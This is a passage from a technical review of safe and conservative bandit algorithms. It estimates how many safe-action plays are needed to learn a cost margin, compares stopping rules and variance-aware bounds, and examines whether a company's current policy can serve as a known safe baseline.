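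The estimate takes up a smaller share of a longer run, because log K grows slowly. In a run of a million rounds, estimating a margin of 0.1 takes between 22,100 and 88,400 plays of the safe action, or 2 to 9 per cent of the run. With the app's margin of 0.02, the run would need at least 530,000 users before the estimate could finish within the run, and about 2.35 million before it was sure to.

These figures depend heavily on the noise in the observed costs. Amani and colleagues describe the noise by a scale σ, meaning roughly that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their assumptions allow any σ, but the constants in their stopping rule suit σ = 1. For another value, w becomes 2σ√(log K / k) and both limits on k are multiplied by σ². If every observed cost lies between 0 and 1, as when a user either opts out or stays, σ = ½ is always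 large enough, and the learner needs a quarter as many plays as with σ = 1.

| Margin | Plays with σ = 1 | Plays with σ = ½ | Plays with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 590 to 2,360 | 150 to 590 | 6 to 24 |
| 0.2 | 3,700 to 14,700 | 920 to 3,700 | 37 to 150 |
| 0.1 | 14,700 to 58,900 | 3,700 to 14,700 | 150 to 590 |
| 0.02 | 368,000 to 1.47 million | 92,000 to 368,000 | 3,700 to 14,700 |

(All for K = 10,000.)

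A company can't get from the second column to the third just by grouping users. If it treats 25 users as one play and records their average, σ falls from ½ to 0.1 and the number of plays falls by a factor of 25, but each play now takes 25 users, so the total number of users stays the same.

The learner must also be given σ. If the true σ is 2 and the learner uses the constants for σ = 1, its safety allowance w covers only about three standard errors of the average instead of six. It then stops too early more often than the theory allows, with an estimate that may exceed the true margin.

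### Ways to shorten it

Much of the length comes from how the rule corrects for repeated checks of the average. It divides the permitted error among the K counts, as if each check carried a separate risk. But the average after 5,001 plays is almost the same as the average after 5,000, so if one is accurate, the other very probably is too.

A confidence sequence takes advantage of this. It is a series of intervals, one for each count, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. The bound of Amani and colleagues is a crude example, with a width that depends on log K. The widths of better ones depend on log log k, which is about 2.2 at k = 10,000. They also don't need a fixed K, so a company can use them without knowing how long it will keep experimenting.

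The simplest improvement is to check the stopping rule less often, for example only after 1, 2, 4, 8 plays and so on up to 8,192, which is 14 checks. With costs between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the learner stops after 3,700 to 14,700 plays under the original rule with σ = ½. If the company accepts a total error probability of 5 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent, the range falls to about 2,600 to 10,300. Checking only 14 times lowers it further, to about 1,270 to 5,060. Because the learner can stop only at a scheduled check, it then stops after 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 plays, all of which leave part of a 10,000-round run for exploration.

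A second saving comes from the variance. The value σ = ½ allows for a cost that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which has a variance of 0.25. An opt-out probability of 0.03 has a variance of only 0.029. The learner doesn't know this at the start, but it can estimate the variance from the same data. The empirical Bernstein bound, a standard inequality for costs between 0 and 1, then gives the distance

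w = √(2V log(2/δ′) / k) + 7 log(2/δ′) / (3(k − 1))

where V is the variance of the observed costs and δ′ is the error probability allowed for one side of one look. The second term is the price of not knowing the variance, and it fades quickly as k grows.

In the app example, the learner has 16 looks, at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32,768 users, and a total error probability of 5 per cent. If V is close to the true variance, the stopping condition is first met somewhere between about 7,100 and 22,800 users, so the learner stops at the look at 8,192, 16,384 or 32,768. The published constants require at least 368,000 users for the same margin. The estimate is still 2w and lies between half the margin and the whole of it, apart from a further loss when the learner has to wait for its next look.

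Costs in safety problems are often rare events, since a limit usually concerns something that shouldn't happen often. Variance-aware bounds should therefore help in many of the cases where the margin is necessarily small. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, the margin can't exceed 0.05, but the variance of a safe yes-or-no cost is also below 0.05.

The published experiments don't test how well this estimation works in practice. Pacchiano and colleagues used safe actions with a known cost of 0 in both their 2020 experiments and their later tests of LC-LUCB, so the learner didn't need to estimate it. Amani and colleagues don't describe an opening period of safe play in their experiments either.

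The noise scale in their synthetic test was 0.01, so with the right constants, estimating a margin of 0.1 would have taken only two to six plays of the given safe action. With the published constants, estimating even the largest possible margin, 0.5 for a safe action with a cost of 0, would have taken at least 590 of the 10,000 episodes.

A second test by Amani and colleagues used Frozen Lake, a standard simulated task in which an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid while avoiding dangerous squares. The cost of a move was the probability of landing on a dangerous square, the threshold was 0.1, and the researchers gave the agent a safe move for every square. The agent had ten episodes of up to 1,000 moves each. The margin can't exceed 0.1, so the stopping rule would require at least 3,700 plays with σ = 1, or 920 with σ = ½. The rule counts plays separately for each square and time-step, so the agent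 could have collected at most ten for each. The test therefore relied on the safe moves' costs being known, and its result is no evidence for the version in which they aren't.

### What the learner does with the estimate

After the opening period, Amani and colleagues let the learner also use its estimates of the safe action's cost to work out which other actions are safe. Their proof covers the accuracy of the margin estimate but not this second use, where an error that made the margin estimate too cautious can become dangerous.

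In the app example, suppose the daytime message costs 0.03, but the learner has estimated the margin at 0.01, half its true size, and so treats the cost as 0.04. It then sends many users an average of half a night-time message a day. If a full night-time message costs 0.025, the average cost of this plan is 0.03 + 0.0125 = 0.0425. The learner subtracts 0.04, which leaves 0.0025 for half a message, and so estimates that a full one costs 0.005. It predicts that the plan with one night-time message every night will cost 0.045, which is within the limit of 0.05, but the true cost is 0.055.

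The uncertainty allowance for night-time messages hides this error at first. The allowance shrinks as data accumulate, but the error remains until the learner has played the unsafe plan long enough for the new data to correct it. Overestimating the safe action's cost makes that action look worse and everything the learner adds to it look better.

Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the problem in both versions of their work. Their learner also begins by playing the safe action for a period, but it then uses the data to estimate the cost weights by least squares in all directions, including that of the safe action, rather than subtracting an estimated cost. The confidence set therefore includes the uncertainty about the safe action. The estimated margin is used only in the reward bonus, so an error in it may make the learner explore too little or too much, but the cost test remains valid.

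With this approach, the safe action no longer passes the test automatically. After n plays, its highest plausible cost is about ĉ + β/√n, where β is the width of the confidence set and grows roughly like the square root of the number of dimensions d. With 20 dimensions, σ = 1, 10,000 rounds and an error probability of 1 per cent, β is about 17.6 (taking the penalty λ and the bounds on the lengths of actions and weights all as 1). Reducing β/√n to half of a margin of 0.5 then takes about 5,000 plays, twice as many as the longest opening period under the stopping rule. The learner can always return to the safe action, which is known to be safe, but it can't certify a step away from that action while the action itself fails the test. A simple remedy is to keep an additional bound based on the plain average of the safe action's costs, since the accuracy of that average doesn't depend on d.

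In both papers, the estimated margin must be at least half the true one. This lower bound limits regret, but even an absurd estimate of 1 would satisfy it. Optimism about rewards also requires that the estimate not exceed the true margin, which the remarks describing the method indicate only with the word "conservative".

In the 2024 version, the learner also estimates the safe action's reward, r₀, because the bonus depends on 1 − r₀. Its estimate of 1 − r₀ must not be too low. The remark sets the ratio of the reward scaling to the cost scaling equal to the estimate of 1 − r₀ divided by the estimated margin. With exact estimates, this ratio would be 0.5/0.02 = 25 for the app, but the paper's theorem uses 1 + 2 × 0.5/0.02 = 51. To keep the guarantee, the learner should use the theorem's full formula with an upper confidence bound for 1 − r₀ and a lower confidence bound for the margin.

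### The reward lost in the meantime

While it plays the safe action, the learner forgoes whatever the best safe action would have added. Pacchiano and colleagues bound this loss by a constant times

log(T/δ) · max( (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)², 1/(1 − r₀) )

where T is the number of rounds and δ the permitted error probability. Each play loses at most 1 − r₀. Estimating the margin to within a factor of two takes a number of plays of the order log(T/δ)/(τ − c₀)², and estimating 1 − r₀ equally well takes log(T/δ)/(1 − r₀)². Multiplying the larger of these numbers by 1 − r₀ gives the bound.

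The first term has the same form as the margin term in the lower bound on regret, (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²), apart from the logarithm and the constant. That lower bound applies even when the learner is given c₀, so in the worst case, not knowing c₀ adds little more than a logarithmic factor to a loss that no learner can avoid, if constants are ignored. But the constants can be large. For K = 10,000 and σ = 1, the loss from forced safe play under the rule of Amani and colleagues can be 3,100 to 12,400 times the margin term. Theorists usually ignore such factors, but they matter to a company with 10,000 users.

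The second term grows without limit as r₀ approaches 1, so the learner loses most when its safe action is already nearly perfect and it has little left to gain. For example, if r₀ = 0.99 and the margin is 0.2, measuring the margin takes a number of plays proportional to 1/0.2² = 25. Measuring the remaining 0.01 of reward takes a number proportional to 1/0.01² = 10,000, which is 400 times as many.

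The learner can estimate r₀ from the same plays it uses to estimate the margin. When it finishes, its average reward r̂ is within w of r₀, provided the rewards are no noisier than the costs. It can then use 1 − r̂ + w in the bonus in place of 1 − r₀. This value is never too low, and it is too high by at most 2w. Since the estimated margin is also 2w, the error adds at most 2 to the bonus multiplier. In the example, the learner would have a multiplier of at most 3.2, compared with 1.1 if it knew everything, and would avoid almost all of the extra plays.

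The learner could also begin to explore before its margin estimate is final. As soon as ĉ + w is below τ, it has good evidence that the margin is positive. If the average is close to c₀, this happens after about 4 log K / (τ − c₀)² plays, a ninth of the usual stopping time. In the version of Pacchiano and colleagues, starting early wouldn't endanger safety, because the cost test doesn't use the margin estimate. The bonus would be very large at first and fall as the estimate improved. Their regret bound doesn't cover this variant, because the bound relies on the estimate being accurate to within a factor of two from the start of exploration.

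How much the lost reward matters depends on what it is measured against. Regret measures it against the best safe action, which is not yet known. If the known safe action is the company's current policy, the company earns the same during the opening period as it did before. The opening period then only delays improvement, and a company with good records of its current policy may be able to use them to avoid the delay.

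### When the safe action is not safe

The procedure assumes that the action is safe. Suppose it is not, so that c₀ is above τ. Except with a small probability, the average ĉ is at least c₀ − w at every count, so ĉ + 3w is at least c₀ + 2w, which is above τ. The learner then plays the unsafe action for the entire run, and the procedure gives no warning that anything is wrong.

If the learner is still playing the supposedly safe action after 10,000 rounds, the action may be unsafe, or it may be safe with a margin too small to measure.

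A second rule can separate many of these cases. The learner raises an alarm when ĉ − w exceeds the threshold τ. If the action is safe, the alarm sounds with probability at most 1/K. If the action's cost exceeds τ by e, the alarm must sound once 2w is smaller than e. With costs between 0 and 1, this takes at most 4 log K / e² plays, and usually about log K / e².

Suppose one message a day really drives away 15 users in 100, and the threshold is 5 in 100. In a run of 10,000, the alarm will usually sound after about 920 users, and at the latest after about 3,700. By the 920th user, about 138 people have opted out, which is three times the limit, so the alarm can reduce the damage but can't prevent it. The alarm is easy to add because it uses data that the learner already collects, and it should stay on after the opening period whenever the learner returns to the safe action.

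If neither rule has fired after 10,000 plays with σ = ½, the true cost may lie anywhere from 0.12 below the threshold to 0.06 above it. For the app, this means any opt-out probability from 0 to 0.11. Variance-aware bounds would narrow the range, but they still could not show which side of the threshold the cost is on if it is extremely close. The company should decide beforehand what to do if neither rule fires, because otherwise the learner will carry on.

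The average can also mislead when costs change over time, because it weights old and recent observations equally. If users become less patient and the opt-out probability rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.04 during the opening period, the average will be 0.03. The learner will then estimate a margin of 0.02 when only 0.01 is left. An estimate that was accurate at the end of the opening period can also become outdated if costs change later.

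Long opening periods make this worse. With σ = ½, the app needs at least 92,000 plays, which would take three months at 1,000 users a day. In that time, the season could change or a competitor could release a new product. The variance-aware version would take between 8 and 33 days. The learner can also average only recent costs, but then it has less data. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 15,000 recent users to bound the opt-out probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Those users take about 15 days to arrive, so a learner that relies on this bound can't follow changes that happen within two weeks.

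Even when the opening period goes well, the learner finds out only the cost of a daytime message, so it starts exploring with no more knowledge of night-time messages than it had in the first round. In an MDP, it may also have to repeat the opening period in many states.

### When the limit applies to each actual cost

So far the limit has applied to expected cost, but limiting the average is not enough to prevent some harms. A boiler can burst at a peak in pressure even if its average pressure is within the limit.

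If the limit applies to the cost that actually occurs in each round, the margin must also allow for noise. Suppose the pressure limit τ is 0.5 and the safe setting gives an average pressure c₀ of 0.4, so the margin τ − c₀ is 0.1. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit is five standard deviations above the average, and the probability of exceeding it even once in 10,000 rounds is about 0.3 per cent. With the same average and margin but a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is only two standard deviations away, and the pressure will exceed it about 230 times in 10,000 rounds.

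With noise of scale σ, a margin of σ√(2 log(T/δ)) is enough to keep all T rounds within the limit with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 rounds and an error probability of 5 per cent, this is about 4.9σ. Playing the safe action more often doesn't reduce this margin, because more data make the learner more certain of the average cost but don't reduce the noise in each round.

When costs are yes-or-no, the change rules out the company's present plan and almost any other plan that involves sending messages. An opt-out has a cost of 1, which is above any threshold below 1, so a plan is safe only if nobody on it ever opts out.

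Forced safe play also gives much weaker evidence, because the learner now has to know how high the cost can go, and an average doesn't show this. The learner could count violations instead. If it sees none in 10,000 plays, it can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a violation is at most about 3 in 10,000, which still allows for an average of three violations in the next 10,000 plays. To guarantee none, the learner needs prior knowledge about the noise, such as a firm upper limit on its size. If the noise can never exceed b, the usable margin is τ − b − c₀, and the learner can estimate c₀ by averaging as before.

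The stricter limit is easier to work with in one respect, because a single cost above τ proves that the supposedly safe action is unsafe. The alarm can therefore sound at the first violation instead of after hundreds of observations.

*Safety by Design* sets this kind of limit, but its learner does not need to estimate the margin because the model fixes the cost of the zero action at zero. The question is instead whether the model is right that doing nothing has zero cost every time.

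## The current policy of a company as the safe action

Amani and colleagues' first example of a safe action is the one a company would take under its current strategy. The example goes back at least to *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), which describes Zonlex, a fictional company whose best engineers have refined its web page's content over the years. The manager wants a bandit algorithm to find better content, but Zonlex can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its current revenue at any point.

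For Zonlex, the current page is safe by definition, because a page is safe if it earns at least 90 per cent of what the current page earns. A limit on opt-outs is a fixed number, and a company's current plan may exceed it. Later papers applied the example to fixed limits, so they had to assume that the company's current policy meets the limit.

These papers offer little evidence that a company knows how well its current policy performs. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) argues that a company usually has a lot of data from its own strategy, and therefore a good estimate of how well that strategy performs. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* and *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) cite this argument without adding figures. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) says more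 candidly that it assumes a known, constant reward for "ease of analysis".

### What must be true of the policy

The company must have recorded the cost. Zonlex counts clicks because clicks bring in money, but it may have no count of the visitors who found the page misleading. The records must also link each cost to the plan that caused it. If a user opts out two weeks after a burst of messages, and the company has changed her plan in the meantime, the opt-out counts against the wrong plan. If she deletes the app without opting out, the records may show no cost.

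The current policy's cost must also be below the limit by some margin. A company that has sent one message a day for years has shown that it tolerates the resulting opt-outs, but the opt-out rate may still exceed a 2 per cent limit that the company set last week. The company may even have set the limit because users were complaining about the messages. If it instead sets the limit at the current opt-out rate, so that things get no worse, the margin is zero.

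The current policy is a known safe action only if conditions have not changed since the company collected the data. The linear models in these papers allow users to differ from round to round, but they treat the weights that link actions to rewards as fixed. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) also assumes that the reward of the baseline (the policy already in use) stays between two fixed bounds throughout the run. But a company may be looking for a new policy because its current one has become less effective.

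Finally, the company must still be able to choose the policy for every user, with an acceptable risk of opting out for each of them. It may have switched off the old software, or a supplier may have stopped selling the old product. Even if the policy is still available, the opt-out probability can be acceptable on average but much too high for some users. Suppose 90 per cent of users are long-standing ones with an opt-out probability of 1 per cent, and the other 10 per cent are newcomers with a probability of 6 per cent. The overall rate is 1.5 per cent, but under a stage-wise limit of 2 per cent the policy is unsafe for every newcomer. This is easy to miss in the records, because users who opt out disappear from later data and the more patient ones remain.

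### Using past records instead of forced safe play

A company that meets these conditions can skip the opening period of safe play. Past rounds under the current policy give the same information as new rounds of safe play, so the company can estimate the margin from its records before the first round.

In an invented example, the limit is 2 per cent opt-outs, the current rate is 1.5 per cent, and the run lasts one million rounds, so the margin is 0.005. With the constants for costs between 0 and 1, the stopping rule of Amani and colleagues needs at least 16 × ¼ × log(1,000,000) / 0.005² plays, which is about 2.2 million. Forced safe play would therefore fill the entire run, whereas a company with several million past users could have an estimate on the first day.

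Most of these records are no longer needed if the bound accounts for the low variance of rare events, which is about 0.0148 at an opt-out rate of 1.5 per cent. Using this variance instead of ¼ reduces the minimum to about 130,000 records, although the second term of the empirical Bernstein bound raises it to about 180,000.

Past records have another advantage, because the company can check their average once instead of after every play. If it accepts a total error probability of 5 per cent, it needs far fewer records:

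| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Published rule, for costs between 0 and 1 | 2.2 to 8.8 million |
| Variance-aware bound, with the same allowance for error at each check | 180,000 to 620,000 |
| Variance-aware bound, one check, 5 per cent error | 28,000 to 99,000 |

The company can't yet estimate the margin to within a factor of two if it has fewer records than the lower figure, but it almost certainly can with the higher figure. If it only wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the plan meets the limit, about 7,400 records are enough, provided that the rate in them is 1.5 per cent.

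These counts apply to independent records. If 1,000 users each appear on 28 days, the company has 28,000 records from only 1,000 people, some much more patient than others. The number of users may then be a better guide to the precision of the estimate than the number of records.

A large set of old records can also give a precise but outdated estimate. With five million records, the standard error of the opt-out rate is about 0.005 percentage points. If the rate has since risen from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent, the estimate is off by 0.3 points, more than 50 times the standard error, and the true margin has shrunk from 0.5 points to 0.2. Adding more old records won't correct this error. The company could instead check how far its monthly rate has differed from the long-run average in the past. If the difference is 0.2 points, it can subtract that from the estimated margin, which leaves 0.3. It could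 also keep a small control group on the current plan throughout the run and use it to update the estimate.

Like forced safe play, records of the current plan don't replace exploration. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that data from the baseline may give a good estimate of the unknown weights only in a limited subspace, the directions in which the baseline's actions vary. A company that has varied its plans can learn more from its records, but only if it knows why each user got her plan. If staff sent night-time messages to enthusiastic users and didn't record the reason, the data will make those messages look safer than they are.

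### Limits set relative to the current policy

In conservative bandits, safety means staying close to the baseline's reward, so it doesn't matter whether the current policy meets a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues require that after every round t, the total expected reward of the arms played so far be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where μ₀ is the baseline arm's expected reward and α is the fraction that the company is willing to lose. For Zonlex, α is 0.1.

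This constraint is cumulative, so the learner can build up surplus reward by playing the baseline and use it to experiment. Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1. The learner must then earn at least 0.45 per round on average, and each play of the baseline adds αμ₀ = 0.05 to the surplus. An untried arm might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45. Nine plays of the baseline therefore provide enough surplus for one trial of an arm about which the learner knows nothing. The quantity αμ₀ has the same role as the safety margin under a cost limit.

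The simplest method in the paper, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until the budget covers the worst loss that later learning could cause. If that loss is 1,000 and each round adds 0.05 to the budget, this takes 20,000 rounds. Like forced safe play, this is an opening period, but the learner uses it to build up the budget rather than to measure. It multiplies the bound on regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), here 20. The paper's better method, Conservative UCB, builds up the budget only when it needs to. Before trying an arm, it computes a lower confidence bound on the budget that would remain, and it plays the baseline if that bound is negative. This adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case.

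A plain A/B test also meets this constraint. If Zonlex shows untested pages to at most 10 per cent of its visitors at every stage, it loses at most 10 per cent of its expected revenue, because the expected revenue from the other 90 per cent is unchanged. It doesn't need to know what the current page earns. But it has to decide when to stop the test. Two pages that earn almost the same can take a very long time to tell apart, while stopping early may mean missing an improvement. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a fixed limit on opt-outs, where the permissible share of experimental users depends on the margin.

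The basic form of Conservative UCB requires a known μ₀. Wu and colleagues consider this reasonable when a company has used the baseline for a long time, and report that having to learn μ₀ is "not a great hindrance".

Kazerouni and colleagues extend the idea to users who differ. Their baseline is a policy that picks an action for each user, and their algorithm, CLUCB, requires the expected reward of every action the policy picks. The company must therefore know much more than one average. In the example of newcomers and long-standing users, it would need a separate figure for each group. CLUCB's regret is then at most that of an ordinary linear bandit plus a term that doesn't grow with the length of the run.

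Khezeli and Bitar assume less knowledge but impose a stricter limit. The expected reward must stay above a threshold b in every round, and the learner needs only a baseline arm whose expected reward is known to be at least b₀, a number above b. This suits a company well, because it can use a lower confidence bound from its records as b₀. The bound must be reasonably tight, since the learner's room to explore is b₀ − b. If the true expected reward is 0.50, the bound is 0.48 and the threshold is 0.45, the learner has 0.03 to work with instead of 0.05. Khezeli and Bitar note that any arm meets their assumption if b₀ is set to its worst possible expected reward, but the limit would then protect nobody because the threshold would have to be even lower.

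Their simulation shows how much the two constraints differ. The baseline had an expected reward of 2.24, and the threshold was 80 per cent of that. Their algorithm, SEGE, mixed the baseline with a random arm in a proportion of 0.224 and stayed above the threshold in all 250 runs. CLUCB fell below the threshold at an early stage, as its cumulative constraint permits, but had lower regret at first.

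### Estimating the baseline's reward while learning

Kazerouni and colleagues also give a version, CLUCB2, for a baseline whose reward is unknown. It has no separate opening period. In each round, the learner considers all the rounds in which it has explored, plus the current one. For these rounds, it calculates the lowest total reward consistent with the data for its own actions and the highest for the baseline. It explores if its own total, plus the budget from earlier baseline plays, is large enough compared with the baseline's total even under these unfavourable assumptions. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which both adds to the budget and improves the estimates.

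*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* applies the same principle to each round separately. The basic algorithm, SCLTS, is given the baseline's reward in every round and may play only actions whose expected reward is at least 1 − α times that reward. When the baseline's reward is unknown, a modified version, SCLTS2, requires an action's lowest plausible reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's highest plausible reward.

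Suppose that α is 0.1, the baseline earns 0.50, and a new action earns the same. If the learner knows the baseline's reward, it can play the new action once it has measured that action's reward to within 0.05. If it is equally uncertain about both rewards, by an amount u, it needs 0.50 − u to be at least 0.9 × (0.50 + u), so u must fall to about 0.026. This is smaller than 0.05 by a factor of 2 − α. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of observations, the learner needs about (2 − α)² times as many observations, or 3.6 times as many here. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* gives the same factor as the effect of not knowing the baseline's reward.

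In CLUCB2, the number of baseline plays depends on how good the baseline is. Let r be a lower bound on the baseline's reward and Δ a lower bound on how far it falls short of the best action's reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of baseline plays is at most 1/(αr(αr + Δ)) when the baseline's reward is known and 1/(αr)² when it isn't. With α = 0.1, r = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, these bounds are 80 and 400. If the baseline may already be optimal, Δ is 0 and the two bounds are equal.

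Both methods require the learner to know a lower bound r on the baseline's reward. The margin for exploration is α times that reward, so it is at least αr. CLUCB2 can therefore credit every baseline play with at least αr before it has any useful data. In forced safe play, the learner knows only that the margin is positive and has to estimate its size. A company whose records give a firm lower bound can use a method like CLUCB2 and estimate the baseline's reward as it goes, while a company without one has to measure the margin first, as in forced safe play.

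In the simulation by Kazerouni and colleagues, CLUCB followed the baseline at first and then began to explore, sooner for larger α. The problems had 100 arms, the baseline was the tenth best, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs. CLUCB never broke the constraint, but the same algorithm without the safety test broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds. The learner knew the baseline's reward in this simulation, and the paper reports no simulation of CLUCB2.

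### How often the learner returns to the baseline

SEGE and SCLTS both play a mixture of the baseline and a random action when they have too little information. SEGE requires the information in the least explored direction to grow in proportion to √t, so it plays the mixture up to the order of √T times in T rounds. SCLTS requires it to grow only like log t, which is enough to ensure that the best action passes the safety test. Each play of the mixture adds information in every direction, and *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* therefore proves a bound of order log T on the number of baseline plays.

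For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, but the constants matter more than this comparison suggests. One case in the paper's simulation has two dimensions, α = 0.2, a baseline reward of 0.5 and a best possible reward of 0.64. With those settings and an error probability of 1 per cent, the theorem's upper bound for a run of 10,000 rounds is about 245,000 baseline plays, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds. The bound becomes informative only in runs longer than roughly 260,000 rounds. The simulation results are more encouraging, since SCLTS played the baseline less often than SEGE even at the start.

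The same paper also covers a limit on a separate quantity, which is closer to the problem of opt-outs. To express a 2 per cent limit on opt-outs in the paper's terms, the company would require at least 98 per cent of users to stay, compared with 98.5 per cent under the current plan. This corresponds to an α of about 0.005. The simulation's α of 0.2 is 40 times larger, which is generous for a company that loses one or two users in a hundred. Since the bound on baseline plays grows at least as fast as 1/α², reducing α to 0.005 would make the bound at least 1,600 times larger if everything else stayed the same.

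### Non-linear models and groups of learners

The methods so far assume that rewards are weighted sums. Deb and colleagues instead use a neural network to predict the cost of each action. The learner usually picks actions with low predicted costs, and it tries others with a probability that falls as their predicted cost rises. Before it plays the chosen action, it adds up the predicted costs so far and an allowance for prediction error. If the total could exceed (1 + α) times the baseline's cumulative cost, it plays the baseline instead. For the company with a 2 per cent limit and a 1.5 per cent opt-out rate, α is one third in this version. The constraint applies only to the cumulative cost, so it doesn't protect each user.

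The basic version assumes that the company knows the baseline's expected cost for every user. An appendix replaces this knowledge with noisy observations of the cost, but the learner needs one in every round, even when it chooses another action. No company can observe whether a user who got the new plan would have opted out under the old one. It would need either an unbiased estimate for that user from past data, or rounds that each cover a batch of similar users, some of whom stay on the old plan.

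Deb and colleagues tested their algorithms on six public classification datasets. Each class was an action, with a cost of 0.01 for the right class and 1 for a wrong one, and the baseline always chose the same class. Both algorithms met the constraint and had lower regret than a conservative linear method. But the baseline was weak. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, always choosing one of them costs about 0.90 on average, the same as guessing at random. With α = 0.1, the limit would be 0.99. The constraint is much harder to meet when the baseline is a strategy that good engineers have refined for years.

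Afsharrad and colleagues study a network of learners, such as several recommender systems, that all play the same action and share what they observe with their neighbours. Each learner has its own rewards, and the limit applies to the average across the network in every round. All of them must know the baseline's average reward, "for example from historical data". A company with many branches could pool its records to get this figure, but the limit would still allow an action that is good on average and very bad for one branch.

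The experiments used synthetic two-dimensional problems with 20,000 rounds, 50 runs and values of α from 0.1 to 0.4. The network of 100 learners stayed within the limit. In theory, pooling across a thousand learners should make the weight estimates about 32 times as accurate as one learner's, but the measured error fell only from 0.00326 to 0.00052, a factor of about six. Almost all of that gain came from the first hundred learners.

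### Evidence from real companies

The papers that introduced these algorithms, from Wu and colleagues in 2016 to Afsharrad and colleagues in 2025, report no trial on a company's live users. Deb and colleagues used real datasets, but they were classification problems turned into bandit problems. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) is closer to practice because it uses data from maize trials, but the data was already recorded, so the test put no crops at risk. For medicine, the other common example, Khezeli and Bitar quote a 2015 review saying that nobody had yet used a multi-armed bandit in an actual clinical trial.

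Companies may run such algorithms without publishing the results. Two of the four researchers who developed CLUCB worked at Adobe, which sells marketing software, and their paper gives personalised advertising as an application. But their published evidence consists of simulations in which they chose the baseline and knew its reward exactly.

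## Having a safe action in every state

A company's current policy covers the situations its users are in now. When actions affect later situations, a new plan can put users in situations that don't appear in the records. For example, a user who has received five messages a day for a week may react badly to one more. If the limit applies every day, the learner needs a plan it knows to be safe for that user too.

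Amani and colleagues assume that every state s has a known safe action, a₀(s). The action is the same at all H time-steps of an episode, but its cost may differ between them. With 100 states and 3 time-steps, somebody must supply 100 safe actions, plus 300 costs if the learner is to know the costs exactly.

### How SLUCB-QVI uses the assumption

At the start of each episode, SLUCB-QVI works backwards from the last time-step to the first. For each state at each time-step, the learner finds the permitted actions, which are those that pass the cost test. It estimates the reward each permitted action would lead to over the rest of the episode, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the best permitted action in the next state, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It then plays the episode, taking the permitted action with the highest estimate in each state it reaches. As in LC-LUCB, the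 safe action always passes the test, so the learner has a permitted action in every state.

The multiplier on the bonus is 2H/(τ − c₀) + 1, where c₀ is the cost of the safe action in that state at that time-step. The episode length H appears because a cautious action can reduce the immediate reward and may also lead to a worse state, and the reward at stake over a whole episode can be as high as H. For H = 3, the multiplier is 16 when the margin τ − c₀ is 0.4 and 151 when it is 0.04.

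The regret bound contains the largest multiplier in any state, which is the multiplier of the state with the smallest margin. If 99 states have a margin of 0.4 and one has a margin of 0.04, that one state makes the main term of the bound nearly nine times as large, even if the learner rarely visits it.

The proof supports a tighter regret bound than the one in the theorem. Each visit adds regret in proportion to the multiplier of the state the learner is in, and only the last line of the proof replaces this multiplier with the largest one. Suppose the difficult state accounts for one visit in a thousand at each time-step. If we average the squares of the multipliers over all visits, that state raises the main term by about 4 per cent instead of multiplying it by nine. The factor H is also larger than necessary late in an episode. At the last of three time-steps, only one reward is left to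 lose, so a multiplier of 51 is enough at a margin of 0.04.

### Estimating a margin for every state and time-step

If the learner doesn't know the costs of its safe actions, Amani and colleagues apply their stopping rule separately to every pair of a state and a time step. They bound the number of safe plays for each pair but don't work out the regret of the whole procedure.

In a run of 10,000 episodes, a pair with a margin of 0.5 needs 590 to 2,360 plays. A state that comes up at a given time-step in 1 per cent of episodes gets only about 100, so the learner never completes the required plays there. One such state does little harm, because the learner is stuck with the safe action only in those episodes. But if 100 equally common states make up all the visits, each gets about 100 plays and the learner never explores. A run would need at least 72,000 episodes for the learner to have any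 chance of finishing in every state, and about 325,000 to guarantee it.

When the learner knows the safe costs, the regret bound depends on the number of coordinates d in the description of a state and action, not on the number of states. Estimating margins one state at a time makes the bound depend on the number of states again, which undoes much of the benefit of the linear model. If the company describes its users in such detail that no two are ever in the same state, the learner always plays the safe action.

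The learner also can't do all of this at the start, because while it plays only safe actions, it reaches only the states that those actions lead to. Suppose it finishes with these states and then tries sending two messages. Users who got two messages yesterday are in a new state, so the learner has to go back to the safe action for them and start counting from zero.

The confidence level also needs to be stricter, because the error probability of 2/K, where K is the number of episodes, applies to a single pair. With 10,000 episodes, the errors can add up to 6 per cent for 300 pairs and 100 per cent for 5,000 pairs, at which point there is no guarantee. To cover N pairs at the original error probability, the learner needs 1 + log N / (2 log K) times as many plays for each, which is 31 per cent more for 300 pairs. A run contains only KH moves, so the learner can't meet more than KH pairs. Even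 with infinitely many states, the increase for H = 3 is therefore about 56 per cent, far less than the increase from repeating the plays for every pair.

### Whether states could share their data

In the linear model, a single set of weights determines the costs in all states at a given time-step, so a night-time message to one user provides information about night-time messages to others. SLUCB-QVI already uses this information for actions other than the safe one. The stopping rule does not use it, because it averages only the costs observed in the state concerned.

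The learner could estimate the weights by least squares from every visit at that time-step, and use them to predict the cost ĉ of the safe action in each state, with an uncertainty w. The stopping condition ĉ + 3w ≤ τ would work as before, except that data from similar states might allow a state to satisfy it on the learner's first visit.

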